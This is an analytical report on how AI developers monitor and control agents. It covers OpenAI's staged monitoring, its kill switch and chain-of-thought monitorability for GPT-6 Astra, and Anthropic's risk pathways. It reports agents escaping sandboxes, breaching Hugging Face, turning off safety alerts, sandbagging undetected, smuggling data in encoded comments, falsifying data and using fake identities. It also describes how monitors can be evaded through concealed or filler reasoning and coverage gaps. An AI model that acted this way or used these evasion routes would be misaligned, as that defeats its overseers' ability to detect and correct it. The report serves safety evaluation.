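| Investigating agent | An AI agent reads the full history, checks what the task was for and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence | Whatever the reviewing model flags |
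| Automated investigation | A further check compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents | Flagged cases from sensitive work |
| Human responders | Staff examine the evidence and the affected systems, then contain the incident | Cases that a security investigator considers serious enough |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that the later stages use more computing power per case. A probe needs little because it uses numbers the monitored model has already computed. The reviewing model has to read a long stretch of text, and an investigating agent may read everything the first agent did and then write its own programs.

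Running the cheap stage first saves most of the money. In an invented example, a developer monitors 1,000 agent sessions that each use $10 of computing power. The probes flag 100 sessions, and the random sample adds 45 (5%) of the other 900, for a total of 145.

| Stage | Sessions examined | Cost per session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 1,000 | $0.10 | $100 |
| Reviewing model | 145 | $4 | $580 |
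| Investigating agent | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| Automated investigation | 3 | $40 | $120 |

Monitoring costs $1,000 in total, or 10% of the cost of the sessions. Without the probes, the reviewing model would have to read all 1,000 sessions, and the total would rise to at least $4,320, or 43%. Sending an investigating agent into every session would cost $20,000, twice as much as the sessions themselves.

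The drawback of this saving is that later stages see little of what the probes miss. OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms, but is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The 5% sample helps with that study. If the probes always missed some kind of misbehaviour and it happened 20 times, there would be a 64% chance that at least one case reached the reviewing model. The sample can therefore reveal such a gap over weeks, but it would probably not stop a single serious incident. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes, so OpenAI pays for a full review of that work.

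Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run probes first and pass suspicious cases to a language model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). Their systems look for customer misuse, such as requests for help with weapons. They show that probes work as a low-compute first stage in real products, but the companies did not build them to catch a model acting against its developer.

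### What the 20% covers

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored (running a trained model to produce output). The overhead varies between workloads (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*). OpenAI says it will not bill customers for the extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

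The figure applies only to the work the August system covered, in which models used tools, so it does not mean that OpenAI's total computing bill rose by a fifth. Help Net Security reported that the system covered tool use in the training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by Astra. Leaving out chatbots that answer questions without tools is a sensible way to limit the overhead, because they can do less damage on their own. OpenAI has since extended the system, so the overhead may have changed.

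If a developer spent $20 million a month on monitored inference (an invented figure), a 20% overhead would come to $4 million a month. This is far more than the roughly $100,000 a month for the test and the safeguard in the first section's invented examples. A developer should therefore expect to pay for monitoring for as long as it uses its models, and to pay more as it uses them more.

The 20% also excludes the people who answer the alerts. Suppose agents complete a million sessions a day and the automated stages raise a false alarm in one of every 10,000. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from running round-the-clock alerts for everything. Only alerts about frontier training can reach a responder at any hour. Alerts about most other work reach people during business hours, and OpenAI has turned off urgent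 alerts for internal Codex traffic. For some of its work, then, staff attention limits monitoring more than computing power does.

### The July replay and the September escape

OpenAI tested its monitoring system by replaying recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI believes that much warning would have given staff time to stop the agents.

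In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported.

The September case is much stronger evidence than the replay of the July incident. OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying that incident, so it knew what they would have to find in the replay. Monitors built with that knowledge would probably pass whether or not they could catch a different kind of escape. A pass is therefore weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that OpenAI has closed the gap that let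 the July agents work unmonitored for days.

Staff had let the run continue after a security alert in June, and the replay also could not show whether they would have acted differently on a better alert. They did act in September, but the escape had already exposed a failure in OpenAI's isolation.

One success is still weak evidence of how often the monitors work. Even if they caught only one escape in twenty, they would have a 5% chance of catching the first one. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of escapes, OpenAI would need 59 catches in a row. It would also need to know about every escape its monitors missed, but escapes that nobody noticed aren't in the record. OpenAI can partly get around this by staging attacks, since it then knows how many there were.

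### Coverage, speed and the power to stop

Monitoring counts as control evidence only if it helps prevent harm as well as reveal it, even when the model is uncooperative. This matters most in training because, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

Gaps in monitoring coverage weaken a control argument more than their size would suggest. OpenAI has said it monitors around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system, used until 21 July, and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover might have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures may cover different periods or measure different things. A monitor that catches 95% of the bad behaviour it reviews would miss about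 5% of all bad behaviour at 99.9% coverage and 14.5% at 90% coverage.

That calculation assumes that bad behaviour is spread evenly. A control argument can't assume this, because an uncooperative model that knew about the gap might misbehave only there, where the monitor would catch nothing. A developer should therefore use records that the monitor doesn't produce, such as the computing cluster's log of every job, to look for unmonitored activity. OpenAI says that it has fixed most of the problems that METR and Redwood found and that it was still working on one fix in late October. The two groups did not assess the later changes.

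OpenAI monitors its customers' use of its models less fully than its own. It uses a version of its internal monitoring system to check customers' use of tools with models above its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but this covers only some of the ways to connect to those models. Privacy commitments can also limit how much of a conversation the monitors can access. The system can pause a conversation and ask the user to review it, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but OpenAI's staff do not routinely see the flagged cases. A developer therefore can't simply reuse evidence about internal monitoring in a safety case for a public release.

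How quickly a developer needs to review an agent's work depends on what the agent might do. In a 2026 analysis, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk management group, applied three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants to a typical AI developer, which they pieced together from public statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, they found that Anthropic and OpenAI review their internal coding agents after a session ends. OpenAI's review comes about 30 minutes later, when someone may already have approved the agent's code and merged it into the company's software.

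A late review can still be useful if the developer can undo what the agent changed, but it is much less useful if the agent has stolen a model's weights. An 18-minute response, like the one in September, would leave about five hours to interrupt an attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's hardest network. But if an alert arrived at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody read it until 9 a.m. on Monday, the delay would be 63 hours, nearly twelve times as long as that run took. For frontier training and internal Codex use, OpenAI is also moving towards reviewing an agent's work at least every 30 minutes while it runs, so that a long task does not postpone the review.

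OpenAI has made the most visible progress on stopping a run. In November it introduced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its model. Raj (2026) describes how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job gets an identity number when it starts, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person orders a stop, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests from research jobs are refused.

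OpenAI put this control in the software that runs the models because researchers write their own job code and change it too often for a safety mechanism there to be reliable. This also makes the evidence less work to maintain, because testers can check a few shared pathways instead of every experiment. Refusing all requests during a failure will sometimes interrupt harmless research, but it prevents agents from escaping the control by disabling the service. Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done, so stopping an agent quickly still depends on a prompt alert.

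OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which models act as agents. In September it had called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. The link to Control Room could make even a fairly simple safety case more useful. If the service blocked jobs whose safety case had expired, work would stop automatically when an assumption in the case no longer held.

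### Tests against an uncooperative model

A control argument also needs tests in which someone tries hard to get past the monitors. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks.

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It also audits real internal traffic and uses red teams. Recorded incidents are realistic, but there are few of them and the developer has already learned from them. Simulated attacks can be numerous and new, but their value depends on the attacker's skill.

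OpenAI is also giving AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. *How we measure alignment* explains that the company can use the misbehaviour they find to check whether its safeguards would still detect and contain it. This tests the monitors on behaviour that a model actually produced, including kinds that nobody thought to write into a simulation. OpenAI plans to make these searches a core source of evidence for its safety cases. As with its tests of sandboxes, the weakness is that an AI tester might leave something out.

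Outsiders will also test some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company. Among other claims, the team will assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

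Six people working for four months is 24 person-months, six times the effort of the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. That would cost $360,000 at the invented rate of $15,000 per person-month. The access matters more than the size of the team. DeepMind's reviewers worked mostly from a published paper, while Apollo will see monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and unreleased models. Thezvi points out that the arrangement still falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

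OpenAI has good evidence that it can detect some escapes and stop a research job quickly. Until results like these are available, there is much less published evidence about how often a model trying to avoid detection would succeed, and a control argument depends on that rate.

### Keeping the monitors current

Evidence about a monitor goes out of date when the model it watches changes. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that a new model behaves differently as soon as it goes into use, while the monitor still applies rules written for the old one. The mismatch is greater if staff get the new model before anyone has finished testing it or built suitable monitors. The riskiest period may therefore be the first days of internal use, when the developer knows least about the new model and has monitoring evidence only for the old one.

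A developer can close this gap by testing the monitors on a new model before giving the model broad access. It should treat the old detection results as out of date once the new model arrives, even if they are only a few weeks old. OpenAI accepts that evidence which established confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. Because new frontier models arrive every few months or faster, detection results may not stay valid much longer than capability test results.

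Unlike those tests, a monitor can keep its value by improving along with the models. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of the difference came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol, so swapping in a newer model without rewriting its instructions may waste some of the improvement. Better monitors may also cost more to run, so the developer can't count on the 20% overhead falling as computing gets cheaper.

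Like Google DeepMind, OpenAI tries not to train its models to evade monitors. When a monitor flags an example during reinforcement learning, OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. The monitors run alongside training, so training does not have to wait for each investigation. This policy takes few resources, and without it, alerts could fall while the monitoring became weaker evidence of safety.

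A system can also decay while the models stay the same. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers describe accumulating exceptions to access rules, review requirements that stay fixed as the amount of AI-written code grows, and staff who remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. Each decision may look reasonable, but a rule meant for a once-in-ten-years event has about a 90% chance of not triggering in any given year, so a lack of alerts is a poor reason to delete it. Planting an artificial case from time to time would show whether the rule still works.

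People reviewing the agents' work may become less independent as well. An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did, and reviewers tend to accept that explanation. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become part of people's standard for what looks normal. Reviewers would give the developer a more independent check if they examined the change before reading the explanation, though this would take some time.

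The researchers also found that public safety frameworks often do not name anyone with the power to pause a model. A company may have assigned that job privately, and OpenAI expects its teams to pause activity after a serious alert that they cannot dismiss. Naming one person on each shift would be an easy improvement, because otherwise each team may assume that another will act. The analysis is limited because it relied on public descriptions. One of its methods also assumes that problems arise from people doing their best under pressure, which would not hold if an agent were deliberately working against its controls.

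Some parts of OpenAI's system will stay useful longer than others. Control Room, the logs and the arrangements for responders should last through several generations of models if they are checked regularly. The probes, the reviewing model's instructions and any measured detection rate need to be updated for each new model. A developer that has to choose should build the lasting parts first, because they take longer to put in place and every later monitor can use them. The reviewing model also needs informative material to read, but OpenAI reports that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals.

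## GPT-6 Astra and the reading of written reasoning

Monitors work best when a model writes down what it is about to do. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that reading this chain of thought has been the company's "primary bet" for checking its alignment methods, but that its ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". Three days earlier, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from the model's reasoning.

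### Why written reasoning is cheap and informative

A language model writes one token at a time, and in the usual design each token passes through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, gives this as one of two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. The other is that models struggled to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

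Pachocki argues that if a developer rewards only the results and never grades the written reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

This evidence takes few extra resources to gather because the model already produces the text and a weaker model can read it. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They found, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that monitoring the model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

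A model's written reasoning is informative because many actions have both an innocent and a guilty explanation. A model that does badly on a test may lack the skill or be holding back, and its answers can look the same either way. A sentence in its reasoning about which questions to get wrong would show that it was holding back.

### Five conditions and their indicators

Davies and Bearman (2026) argue in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a chain of thought works only if five conditions hold. They propose that developers publish one indicator for each condition.

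| Condition | How it can fail | Proposed indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | A new design lets the model reason internally | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to relevant details of the model's architecture |
| People can read it | It drifts into compressed shorthand | Average legibility score, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) |
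| It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation the model performed | The model settles on an answer first and justifies it afterwards | Scores on a set of tests for different kinds of unfaithfulness |
| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or cooperates with the model it watches | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | The reasoning becomes too poor to help, or action monitoring catches up | Detection rates for monitors that see actions only, reasoning only, or both |

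Each condition depends on the ones before it, so if an early one fails, the later ones matter less. For example, even an excellent monitor can't make up for reasoning that the model never wrote.

Faithfulness is the hardest condition to check, because unfaithful reasoning can still be readable. Testers can plant a hint in a question and see whether the reasoning mentions its use. They can also alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the model relied on that reasoning. To look for hidden codes, they can reword the text while keeping its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss.

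Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five indicators, but at least one had reported each indicator. The companies define and measure the indicators differently, so tracking one company's models over time is easier than comparing companies. Outside access is the most important indicator, because nobody can verify the other four without the raw reasoning.

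### The 2025 warning and the grading accidents

In July 2025, around forty people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and elsewhere, including Pachocki, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which described readable reasoning as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They asked developers to report monitorability in the documents published with each model, and to weigh it when deciding whether to train or deploy one, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In December, OpenAI introduced a set of monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and later used them on Astra.

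Letting the graders that score a model in training read its reasoning might teach the model to hide that reasoning. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed reasoning to graders while training several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in the training that OpenAI examined.

OpenAI argued that the accident had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and monitorability stayed roughly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the news would otherwise have caused.

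The remaining concern is the scale of training. OpenAI's comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of the grader's scores. If training covered ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guessed it might have, 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion tokens. That might be enough to teach a model to leave out of its reasoning something it rarely mentioned, such as a wish for power, without changing the overall monitorability score. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance of something like this. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress, so the effect would weaken alignment assessments more than control evidence.

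Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. A technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward process while it was training Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI found its own error with an automatic scanner it had built to detect graded reasoning. Using such a scanner in every training run is probably one of the cheaper ways to protect this evidence.

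### What OpenAI and AISI measured on Astra

The ordinary tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) give the model no reason to hide anything. A monitor has to answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer. The monitor's score is the share it catches of cases where the behavior occurred, multiplied by the share it correctly clears of cases where it didn't. A monitor that catches 90% and correctly clears 80% would score 72%, and one that flags every case would score zero.

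Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, both for a monitor that read only the reasoning and for a "full-context" monitor that also saw the actions. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared long chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. It remained on a test of destructive actions and on a test of health questions. In the health test, a planted cue influenced Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as though it had reached them independently.

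A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though not always for a reassuring reason. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image data.

Other tests measured abilities that a model could use to evade a monitor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
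|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction in AISI's version | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a reasoning monitor catches, when the model has instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

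The first two rows report "controllability", a model's ability to control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI had considered the lack of this ability a good thing in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Astra can write a long calculation in alternating capital and small letters. In another test, it had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while reasoning about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

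The third row gives how long a problem, measured in human working time, a model can manage without writing anything down. Astra's result is more than eight times Sol's. AISI warned that Astra's result may be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot, a target planted for the test. When testers didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack. When they told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning at all, but the full-context monitor still caught all of them.

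Sandbagging was harder to catch because it involved no incriminating action. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both models lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9% when told to underperform. On software tasks, a reasoning monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate failures when Astra was told to evade it. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also checked actions, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

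This also weakens inability evidence, because reading a model's reasoning used to be a good way to rule out sandbagging. Astra's results below OpenAI's danger thresholds, including the one for AI self-improvement, therefore deserve somewhat less confidence than the same results from Sol would.

The sabotage tests were more encouraging. Testers gave Astra a real coding task in a copy of OpenAI's systems and a secret second task, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected weights. Astra almost never got past a specialised monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions. But it sometimes avoided the production system's top-priority alert, which pages the security team.

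OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. In one test, Astra had to write software while secretly solving a maths problem hard enough to need 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. A full-context monitor detected the secret problem-solving every time. OpenAI inferred that evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning.

That conclusion may be too hopeful. The monitor was set up to look for irrelevant maths, which stands out in a coding task. A harmful task might need a lot of written reasoning, none of it suspicious. For example, an agent planning to copy files out of a company could write several pages about how the backup system works, as it would for an ordinary repair, without mentioning its plan to copy the files.

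### Recurrent depth

Some researchers suspected that Astra's design was partly responsible. In a standard model, each token goes through the layers once. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block, perhaps several times, before the model writes the next token. This adds computation for each token that nobody can read as text.

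Running some of a model's layers more than once lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, and how much more depends on the number of loops. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 50 of them twice. Each token then passes through 150 layers, and the model still has to write down its reasoning on hard problems. If it runs the same 50 layers 20 times, each token passes through 1,050, and the model can leave far more of its reasoning unwritten.

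The technology publication The Information reported in early September that Astra uses this technique. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes its use as fact and adds that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Davies and Bearman write that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Pachocki said publicly that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is much closer to the first example than to the second.

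OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. This leaves open how much those changes contributed to Astra's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which extra loops would affect most directly.

Recurrent depth could also make written reasoning expensive to preserve. Kahn reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A developer that spends $20 million a month on running its models (the invented figure used earlier for monitored work) would forgo $10 million a month if it gave up a 50% saving to keep the reasoning readable. Monitoring the same work would cost $4 million a month at OpenAI's 20% overhead.

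### Better behaviour that is harder to verify

OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model when it launched, and its tests show large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in realistic workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with the default instructions about when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
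| Attacks an off-limits honeypot during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions found on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The lower monitorability casts most doubt on the last row, because OpenAI judged misbehaviour in those simulations by reading the chain of thought. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, or misbehaviour that was harder to see. As a hypothetical example, if the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious cases, Sol's 73 flags would represent about 81 cases. If Astra behaved no better and also had 81, its 34 flags would mean the monitor caught only 42% of them. A fall in detection that large is unlikely for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, but easier to imagine for deception.

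Most of the other rows depend less on reading the reasoning, since graders can check whether a model attacked a server or made a purchase. But testers also want to know why a model behaved well, so they look in its reasoning for signs that it recognised the test. Astra wrote that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. However, this check can't exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, and Astra writes down less of its reasoning.

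Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo had only three days to test and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

AISI put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, sometimes creating fake identities to win their developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. So the honeypot result of zero didn't hold in a fairly similar situation. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell how far this explained the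 attacks. Still, AISI learned from the reasoning that Astra had often considered the limits of its task before breaking them, which its actions alone would not have shown.

### The dispute over the release

OpenAI released Astra because it regards a model's alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. It argued that Astra is more likely than Sol to respect restrictions, and that the worrying results came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. In practice, OpenAI also monitors actions, and many highly destructive actions are incriminating by themselves. The company has no plans to offer a version of Astra with reasoning switched off. It also promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it did not specify the limit.

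The argument is partly circular. OpenAI accepts weaker monitoring because the model is better aligned, but some of its evidence for better alignment comes from monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the results show the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is less clear which reasoning is unsupervised. Second, models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has made them much smarter even without written reasoning. He thinks better training could help, as could monitors with access to a model's internal activity. He also wrote that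 no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Critics objected to how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and to the precedent it set. *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head". Before Pachocki replied publicly, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports about recurrent depth were true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on the agents' reasoning to work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack.

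Several experts Kahn spoke to worried more about Astra's successors than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

The news site Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it disliked. OpenAI's tests show that Astra can sandbag undetected when told to, but not that it does so unprompted. Because OpenAI detects sandbagging poorly, a lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that Williams is wrong.

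OpenAI's results give more support to the critics' worry about future models than to the claim that nobody can monitor Astra. In OpenAI's specialised tests, a monitor that sees both reasoning and actions still catches nearly all of the sabotage. But the release sets no level of monitorability below which OpenAI would hold back its next model. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI's disclosure attracted significant scrutiny and that the company released the model anyway, so reputational pressure alone may not be enough to stop a release.

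### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Davies and Bearman's audit shows that the other two companies reported smaller changes. Anthropic found that, with the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, but said that the reasoning remained "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". At equal lengths of reasoning, Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

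If Anthropic's models already had considerable control over their reasoning, a slight increase in that control would still leave them hard to monitor. The companies would have to run the same tests under the same conditions to show whose reasoning is most useful today.

### Capability or developers' choices

If monitorability falls because models become more capable, written reasoning will lose strength as safety evidence in much the same way as capability tests. Developers could make this evidence last longer if the fall is instead caused by how they design and train models.

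Some evidence suggests that Astra's capability helps explain its control over its reasoning. OpenAI found that this control rose together with the ability to work without written reasoning. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable model, used the same types of data and training but followed instructions about its reasoning only 23.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for Astra. Information about a monitor also did not lead Sol to start hiding its reasoning. If the training recipe alone explained Astra's behavior, the two models should have been more alike.

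By contrast, Google DeepMind built a more capable model, Argon, without increasing its control over its reasoning at a given length. OpenAI also found that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. It is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning was not responsible, but indirect causes remain possible. Redwood Research's review mentions that rewards for tidy final answers can also affect the reasoning, and that models trained on the outputs of earlier models may inherit their habits.

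The five conditions most plausibly depend on different things. Capability largely determines how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A developer can increase this amount by adding recurrent depth but can't easily stop it from growing. Training has more influence over whether the reasoning the model still writes out is readable and faithful. The detection rate also depends on how much the developer spends on monitors.

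Developers can regain some monitorability by having models reason for longer, because Astra's longer chains of thought gave monitors more information. This would take more tokens and time, so it makes most sense for high-stakes work. It would be less useful against an uncooperative model, which could fill the extra length with harmless text, as Astra did when told to fill its reasoning with text about a sunlit desk.

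Like a monitor's detection rate, a monitorability result applies only to the model tested. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the length of maths problem that a model could solve without writing out its reasoning rose from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. Another increase of the same proportion would bring it to almost four and a half hours. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Astra's figure may be inflated. Still, a developer that plans to rely on written reasoning for several more generations should have other evidence ready in case the increase continues.

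## Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of whether Claude Mythos Preview might work against the people using it. The assessment drew on the model's internal activity as well as what the model wrote and did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concluded that the risk of serious harm from the model's misaligned actions was "very low, but higher than for previous models". By then, Anthropic's staff had been using versions of the model for six weeks.

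Mythos Preview was also the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, by nearly every measure the company had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how both can be true by comparing the model to a mountain guide. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview more access and less supervision than earlier models, so its rare failures could do more damage.

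### Six ways to cause harm

The update covers harm that the model might cause on its own inside Anthropic, and leaves out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Most of the actions it considers would make later, more powerful systems more dangerous, for example by undermining the research meant to keep those systems safe, but would not be catastrophes in themselves.

For any of this to happen, the model has to attempt the action and succeed. Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately, then rated how much each protection helped against six "pathways" to harm.

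| Pathway | Evidence that the model would not try | Other protections |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, very often | Moderate | Staff checking its work: moderate. Monitoring: weak. Training that discourages underperformance: weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Staff checking its work: weak |
| Planting backdoors in code for later models to use | Moderate | Monitoring: moderate. Other security: moderate |
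| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Data review and monitoring: weak. Better safeguards in future: weak |
| Copying model weights out and running independently | Moderate | Limits on the harm it could then do: moderate. Monitoring: weak. Weight security and blocking measures: weak |
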